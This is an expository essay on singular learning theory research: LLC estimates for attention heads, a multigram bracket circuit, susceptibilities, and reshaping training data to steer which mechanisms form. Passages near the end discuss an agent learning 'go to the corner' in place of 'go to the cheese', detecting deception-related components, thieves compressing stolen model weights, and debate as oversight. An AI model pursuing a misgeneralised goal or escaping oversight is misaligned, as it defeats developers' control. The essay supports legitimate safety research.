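Wang and colleagues studied the same language model training run as the stagewise study. They labelled the model's 16 heads by layer and position, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer. To find out what a head does, they replaced its output with the output's average over the data (mean ablation) and examined the thousand predictions that worsened most. They sorted these by pattern automatically, then checked the results by hand.

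They found two previous-token heads, two induction heads and one head that attends almost entirely to the current token. The other eleven were *multigram heads*, which mainly memorise common sequences of tokens. The tokens in a multigram need not be adjacent, as in "prevent ... from".

The researchers then plotted each head's weight-refined LLC over training and used clustering algorithms to group the curves by similarity. In the second layer, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. Given more clusters, they also separated the two multigram heads that specialise in brackets and similar pairs, such as "neither ... nor", from the other four. The algorithms had no information about what any head did, so these groupings are good evidence that the curves reflect the heads' functions.

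The match was less close in the first layer. When the algorithms had to form two groups, they put multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads. Early in training, that head did behave unusually, attending mostly to spaces. Each layer had only eight curves, too few for standard clustering-quality scores to be informative, so the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye.

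Multigram heads with higher LLCs had memorised more sequences. Induction heads had lower LLCs, which fits the idea that the LLC measures description length. An induction head's rule, "find the last time this token appeared and copy what came next", is much shorter than a list of the phrases a multigram head has memorised.

Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on ordinary text, because code repeats variable names and syntax, and that heads specialised in multigrams uncommon in code would have a lower one. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, ended training with nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but 1:6 had a much higher LLC than 1:7 on code.

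The researchers inferred that head 1:6 had partly specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they ablated each head and looked at the predictions this affected most. For 1:6, these more often involved punctuation and special characters. This evidence supports the inference, but it depends on the researchers' reading of selected examples. The LLC curves on code also suggested that 1:7 had formed several thousand steps before 1:6, and a separate ablation test of in-context learning supported this order.

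### The multigram circuit

The refined LLC also led Wang and colleagues to a mechanism they had not been looking for. A one-layer model can memorise simple multigrams, but complex ones may require heads in different layers to work together. To measure how much information each head encoded about simple multigrams, they trained a one-layer transformer and calculated the two-layer model's loss against the one-layer model's predictions instead of real text.

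Early in training, the resulting LLCs were similar to those on ordinary text. They began to diverge around LM3, when the values for the first-layer multigram heads started to fall while those for the second-layer multigram heads were still rising. Since the first-layer heads mostly predicted multigrams throughout training, the researchers did not expect them to lose this information. They suspected that simple multigrams were moving to the second layer and that the first-layer heads were taking on a supporting role.

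Ablations at different points in training turned up examples of heads changing roles. At 8,500 steps, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, and head 0:0 helped with "ago" only when it completed a word such as "Santiago". Head 0:7 first helped complete words like "Fitzgerald" and later became important for closing brackets.

The clearest test concerned head 1:5, which specialises in closing brackets and quotation marks. Ablating this head sharply increased the loss on artificial sentences with parentheses. The researchers then used *path patching*, which changes only the information passing between chosen parts of a network. They ablated the multigram heads in the first layer but let only 1:5 receive the altered signal. For nested brackets, this increased the loss starting around the point in training when they expected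 the heads to begin cooperating. For unnested brackets, it hurt performance during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training.

A comparison of the weights also supported this. From LM4 onwards, the multigram heads in the second layer read more of what those in the first layer wrote. Wang and colleagues called this interaction the *multigram circuit*. As far as they knew, it was the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language.

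Path patching is good evidence that head 1:5 uses information from the first layer to handle nested brackets. It does not show what that information is or how the head uses it. The researchers ablated all the first-layer multigram heads together, so it also does not isolate the role of any one of them. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said, "We still don't fully understand this model". He described the apparent movement of information between layers as a signal that can start an investigation. The researchers then had to use ablations and weight comparisons to establish what was happening.

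### Limits and comparisons

The theory behind the estimator assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss. A network partway through training is usually not at one, so the sampler may find nearby settings with a lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough pull towards w* gave stable estimates anyway, but they had no theory to explain why. The assumption is even less likely to hold when the loss is measured on different data, because a model trained on mixed text need not be at a minimum of the loss on code alone.

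Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee the accuracy of any LLC value in a transformer. They did have "reason to believe" that a head with a higher estimate also has a higher LLC. Their strongest support is indirect, namely that the estimates agree with what the heads turn out to do.

They also asked whether simpler measurements would have worked as well. The Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature in every direction, picked up some of the same stages and partly separated the types of head. It missed the boundary between LM2 and LM3, and its curves were noisier, though its settings were easier to choose. The trace uses the curvature at a single point, whereas the LLC estimate uses the loss and slope at many nearby points, so their agreement is some evidence that both reflect something real. The appendix opens with the claim that the LLC "consistently outperforms"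 the Hessian methods. That is too strong, because they call their own results inconclusive for the Hessian trace on code and for the Hessian rank (roughly, the number of curved directions).

Ablation came closer to matching the LLC. It generally takes less compute, and it also distinguished several types of head. One version, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, ranked the heads at the end of training in almost the same order as the LLC. Ablation was better at showing that 0:0 was unusual, while the LLC made 1:6 and the current-token head easier to recognise. The LLC therefore adds some information, but a researcher who only wanted to sort this model's heads could have done most of the sorting without it.

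To check whether the patterns were specific to one run, Wang and colleagues trained the model three more times from different random starting points. Every run produced a current-token head, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, and the rest appeared to be multigram heads. Two of the four runs had only one induction head. Clusters fitted to the first run classified most heads in the other runs correctly, with a few errors among previous-token and current-token heads.

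The stages were less consistent. Some runs had no LM3, although Hoogland and colleagues had found LM1 to LM4 in all five of theirs. The unexplained fall in LLC during LM3 may therefore not be a necessary part of how this model develops.

All of these runs used the same design and the same kind of data, so they provide only modest support for the agenda's hope that different networks develop the same structures. The model is also tiny, with two layers and no MLPs. There is some evidence that LLC estimates remain meaningful in larger models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), including van Wingerden, found that in the Pythia family of language models, LLC estimates closely track how far a model can be compressed. This tested the LLC as a measure of a whole model's complexity, but did not show whether the curves of individual heads are as easy to interpret in a large model.

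## From observing training to steering it

In early 2025, Timaeus described its work as two tasks, "reading" and "writing". Reading means inferring a network's internal structure from the geometry of its loss landscape. Writing means choosing training data so that the network develops the desired structure. The usual methods for aligning language models already curate training data, but they shape the model's behaviour without controlling its internal structure. Timaeus wanted to understand how patterns in data become mechanisms in the network, so that developers could choose the data deliberately.

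The 2023 case for safety relied on noticing when a dangerous mechanism starts to form, which is easiest if mechanisms form in distinct steps. The newer case depends on reliably predicting how a change in the data will alter the model, which would be useful even if structure grows gradually. It also offers a method for preventing a mechanism from forming, which the 2023 plan lacked, but developers would have to know which internal structures they want. Timaeus still called the developmental perspective central, while noting that one can also use SLT to interpret a model without following its training.

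### Susceptibilities

Both tasks use *susceptibilities*, which Baker and colleagues introduced in 2025. In physics, a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly it responds to a magnetic field. In a neural network, a susceptibility measures how strongly one component, such as an attention head, responds to a small change in the data.

Suppose researchers replace a small fraction h of the training data with copies of one example, such as "Lovelace" following a second "Ada". If L is the overall loss and ℓ is the loss on that example, the new loss is (1 − h)L + hℓ, which changes with h at a rate of ℓ − L. The Bayesian posterior therefore shifts away from settings of the weights where ℓ − L is high. Let φ be the amount by which the overall loss rises when one varies only the head's weights. If φ tends to be high where ℓ − L is high, the shift lowers the average of φ. The susceptibility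 gives the size of this response:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Researchers can estimate it with the sampler they use for the LLC, so they can predict the response to new data without retraining the model.

For example, suppose the sampler visits three settings of an induction head's weights, and researchers look at two possible tokens after the second "Ada":

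| Setting | φ | ℓ − L for "Lovelace" | ℓ − L for "said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 2.60 |

The susceptibility is −0.002 for "Lovelace" and +0.001 for "said". Damaging the head makes "Lovelace" harder to predict, so the negative value suggests that the head normally promotes this token. The same damage makes "said" easier to predict, which suggests that the head normally suppresses it. A real estimate uses hundreds of settings.

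### Mapping a model's responses

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used susceptibilities to visualise how the two-layer language model from the earlier studies developed. For each token in its context, they computed a list of 16 susceptibilities, one for each attention head. They plotted these lists with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together. They coloured the points by type of token, such as numbers, brackets or word endings.

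By the end of training, the points formed a long, thin, striped body that the researchers called the "rainbow serpent". It is thin because one direction accounts for most of the variation, 98.8% at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. A token's position along the body shows how much the heads as a group promote or suppress it. The body thickened during stages LM3 and LM4, when the induction circuit formed and tokens in repeated phrases moved away from the rest.

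Researchers already knew about the induction circuit, but the map also revealed a "spacing fin" that nobody had noticed. Spaces and line breaks had moved out of the main body and lined up by how many similar tokens came just before them. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence of a structure for counting spaces. The layout was similar in four training runs, although all four used the same design and data. The model's tokenizer also produces many separate spaces, so such a structure may be less useful in other models.

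In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet tested whether the fin came from the data. They shortened runs of spaces in the training text and retrained the model, and the fin broke up. They also tried replacing about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, and the new model developed a similar fin for brackets. These experiments show that the map responds to the data as expected, but because the researchers chose the changes by looking at the map, they don't test whether susceptibilities can be used to determine which data to change.

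In the next study in this series, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues, including van Wingerden, calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Their algorithm grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities into 510 clusters, which reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. For example, asterisks meaning multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks marking italics, and different letters used as variable names after a multiplication sign fell into the same cluster.

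The researchers compared their clusters with those features found by sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features. About half of the clusters (259) had a matching feature. This is encouraging because one method works from changes in the weights and the other from activity. However, the features came from a model five times larger. The researchers also warned against reading too much into the match rate, since several features can apply to one token while each token belongs to at most one cluster.

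### Working backwards to the data

Wang and Murfet's main aim in *Patterning* was to use susceptibilities in reverse, by choosing a change in the model and calculating which data would produce it. Let dh be a list of small changes in how much each training example counts, and dμ the resulting changes in the measured properties of the model. If χ is the table of susceptibilities that connects them, then

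dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, and multiplying by it is the equivalent of dividing by a table of numbers. This gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, if any change can. Some targets are unreachable because no available change moves the model in that direction.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues had found that the second-largest pattern of variation in the susceptibilities links this circuit to repeated phrases. So to target the circuit, Wang and Murfet multiplied the training loss on the tokens at one end of that pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models at each setting.

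With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Multipliers of 2 and 4 made them form sooner. Models trained on unchanged data typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. The interventions also changed the model's responses to numbers, word endings and opening brackets, especially when the researchers suppressed the circuit. All three multipliers gave a higher loss on the original data than training on unchanged data.

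The suppression result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Even without SLT, anyone who removed most repeated phrases from the training text would expect fewer induction heads. The researchers also knew in advance which circuit they were targeting and which pattern in the data was associated with it.

The bracket experiment was a harder test. The researchers trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of up to 40 round brackets are correctly nested, as in "(())" but not "))((". They left out of the training data every wrongly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. The researchers could tell which rule a model had learned by testing it on the omitted sequences, which only a model that counts would accept.

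Both rules have the same loss on the training data, so by the free energy formula the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Adding data that raise a rule's LLC should therefore discourage it. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences and compared models that had learned different rules. Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and the measurements suggested they would make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of one kind and tend to have more closing than opening brackets along the way. Wang and Murfet expected these to make the counting rule more complex.

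They replaced some of the incorrect sequences in the training data with one type or the other, and trained 100 models on each version.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

All 100 models learned to count when the training data included more "almost nested" sequences. Adding more "almost equal" sequences led more models to learn the nesting rule, though far from all of them. This is impressive because both rules classify every added sequence as incorrect, so no example directly indicated which rule to prefer.

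The explanation held up in only one of the two cases. The "almost nested" data raised the LLC of models that check nesting and barely affected those that count, as predicted. The "almost equal" data should have raised the LLC of models that count, but it lowered the LLC of every model, most of all those that check nesting. The LLC gap between the rules still changed in the predicted direction, but for a different reason. Wang and Murfet suggested that their changes to the data were too large for the equation, which assumes infinitesimal ones. The method was also much better at producing the cruder rule than the intended one, which is usually the one alignment needs.

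*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) provides another test, in a 15-million-parameter transformer. The model learned to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. Susceptibilities at the squares that must be occupied to complete a path suggested that the model would learn about paths more easily from sparser grids. Models retrained on mostly sparse grids did learn faster, and those trained on mostly dense ones learned more slowly. The researchers tested a prediction about learning speed and did not try to choose between mechanisms.

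### Scaling to billions of parameters

These experiments used tiny models. In its early-2025 update, Timaeus wrote that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". One concern had been that larger models would need far more samples, but Timaeus found that a few hundred, spread over a handful of chains, often gave consistent measurements. It had also adapted the sampler to use different step sizes for different weights, which made the results less sensitive to the settings.

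The most detailed published evidence came that October in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which estimated LLCs for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For models with at least a billion parameters, the researchers used four chains of 100 steps each. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a single high-end GPU. Van Wingerden ran the first searches for good sampler settings, helped with the implementation and managed the experimental infrastructure. Einar Urdshals led the experiments, Edmund Lau developed the theory and Murfet led the project.

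Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so the researchers compared their estimates with how far they could compress each model. Their main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. The fewer values a model needs to keep its loss low, the more compressible it is. In theory, a model with d weights and an LLC of λ needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the loss from rising by more than ε, so a higher LLC requires finer rounding.

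At many checkpoints during training, the researchers found the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), though the fits leave out some checkpoints. Another method, which replaces large tables of weights with products of smaller ones, showed a similar but looser relationship, which flattened out late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

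This supports the claim that the estimates carry information about large models, but the high R² makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In most of the models, the LLC rises smoothly during training while the model becomes harder to compress, so the two follow similar curves. Almost anything else that rises steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledged that their estimates seemed unrealistically low, only in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. The estimates also changed with the inverse temperature, and the only theoretically justified value was too small for stable sampling. The researchers therefore compared checkpoints of the same model using the same settings, and hoped that the errors would not distort those comparisons.

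Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), an outside group, later raised a more serious doubt in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They found that in Pythia-1B the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. When they strengthened the pull toward the trained weights enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depended only on that pull and not on the loss. An estimate can therefore be consistent across runs without describing the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

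Ji and colleagues used a different procedure that stays in the region where the model's predictions barely change. They first identified a circuit for matching brackets by intervening on the model. Then, across 154 checkpoints, they compared the local geometry of all 144 heads and MLP layers with the effect of removing each one. Changes in a simple measure of curvature correlated moderately with changes in these effects (median 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, which limits the measure's use for finding where a mechanism is forming. A measure closer to the LLC was more specific to individual components, but it did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

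Susceptibilities have had a more limited test at scale. When Gordon and colleagues recalculated them in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the original clusters still tended to be near each other. But when they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358, compared with 510 in the smallest. Larger models probably respond to more patterns, so the drop may be due to noisier measurements.

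Steering takes much more compute than measuring. Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment in *Patterning* took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the compute needed to train a model efficiently grows roughly with the square of its size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components grows in proportion to its size. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or intervening only during short critical periods.

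### From structure to safety

Timaeus planned to complete two safety projects with the UK AI Security Institute by April 2025. One, "singular psychometrics", was meant to find out whether SLT could distinguish a model that passes a test by memorisation from one that has learned something general. The other was meant to find out how far a thief could compress a stolen model. A smaller file is easier to smuggle out, so knowing the limit of compression would help developers decide how closely to watch outgoing data.

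The compressibility paper, which the institute funded, addresses the second question. It doesn't provide such a limit, but Urdshals and colleagues describe it as groundwork for one. A thief might also want only a single capability, such as help with cyberattacks. The experiments measured loss on general text, so they don't show how small a file could be and still preserve that capability.

Timaeus had also hoped to demonstrate safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues wrote that susceptibility analysis had not yet been demonstrated at frontier scale.

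A sceptic could accept these results and still doubt that learning theory will help much with alignment. Whether training reaches a solution depends on the path it takes, and the geometry around the solution may reveal little about that path. The bracket experiment partly answers this objection, since ordinary training moved in the direction that local measurements predicted. But knowing how networks learn is different from knowing what they should learn, so the experiment doesn't resolve the doubt about alignment.

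*Patterning* sketches how the two might connect. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for reaching cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. "Go to the corner" may be a simpler rule than "go to the cheese", so the posterior could favour it even though it sometimes fails. The developer could try to add data that make the corner rule more complex, as in the bracket experiment. For honesty, Wang and Murfet suggest requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. This seems too broad as stated, because a model needs to respond to deception to recognise when someone else is lying. Wang and Murfet call these applications prospective and acknowledge that specifying the right structures is itself a problem.

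Resolution, which van Wingerden helped found, similarly conceded in its launch post that SLT might supply "the knobs" (when to intervene in training to influence a model most) but not their settings (how the model should behave). The settings are supposed to come from *scalable oversight*, a family of methods for judging AI work that is too difficult for people to check unaided. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge picks a winner. Ideally, it is easier to win by telling the truth, so the verdicts can serve as a training signal even when the systems know more than the judge.

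The launch post argues that scalable oversight in turn needs learning theory. A proof might show that honest debate is the best strategy for both systems, but the proof is useless if training never finds that strategy in practice. Learning theory could help work out which strategies training can reach and which periods of training matter most. Overseers could then concentrate on those periods.

This division of labour leaves a gap, because patterning needs a target for a system's internal structure and debate is used to judge only what the system says or does. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet could supply that target because they knew both rules and had trained models that followed each one. Developers of a frontier model would not have a list of the possible mechanisms behind its good behaviour, or a separate trained example of each one to measure.
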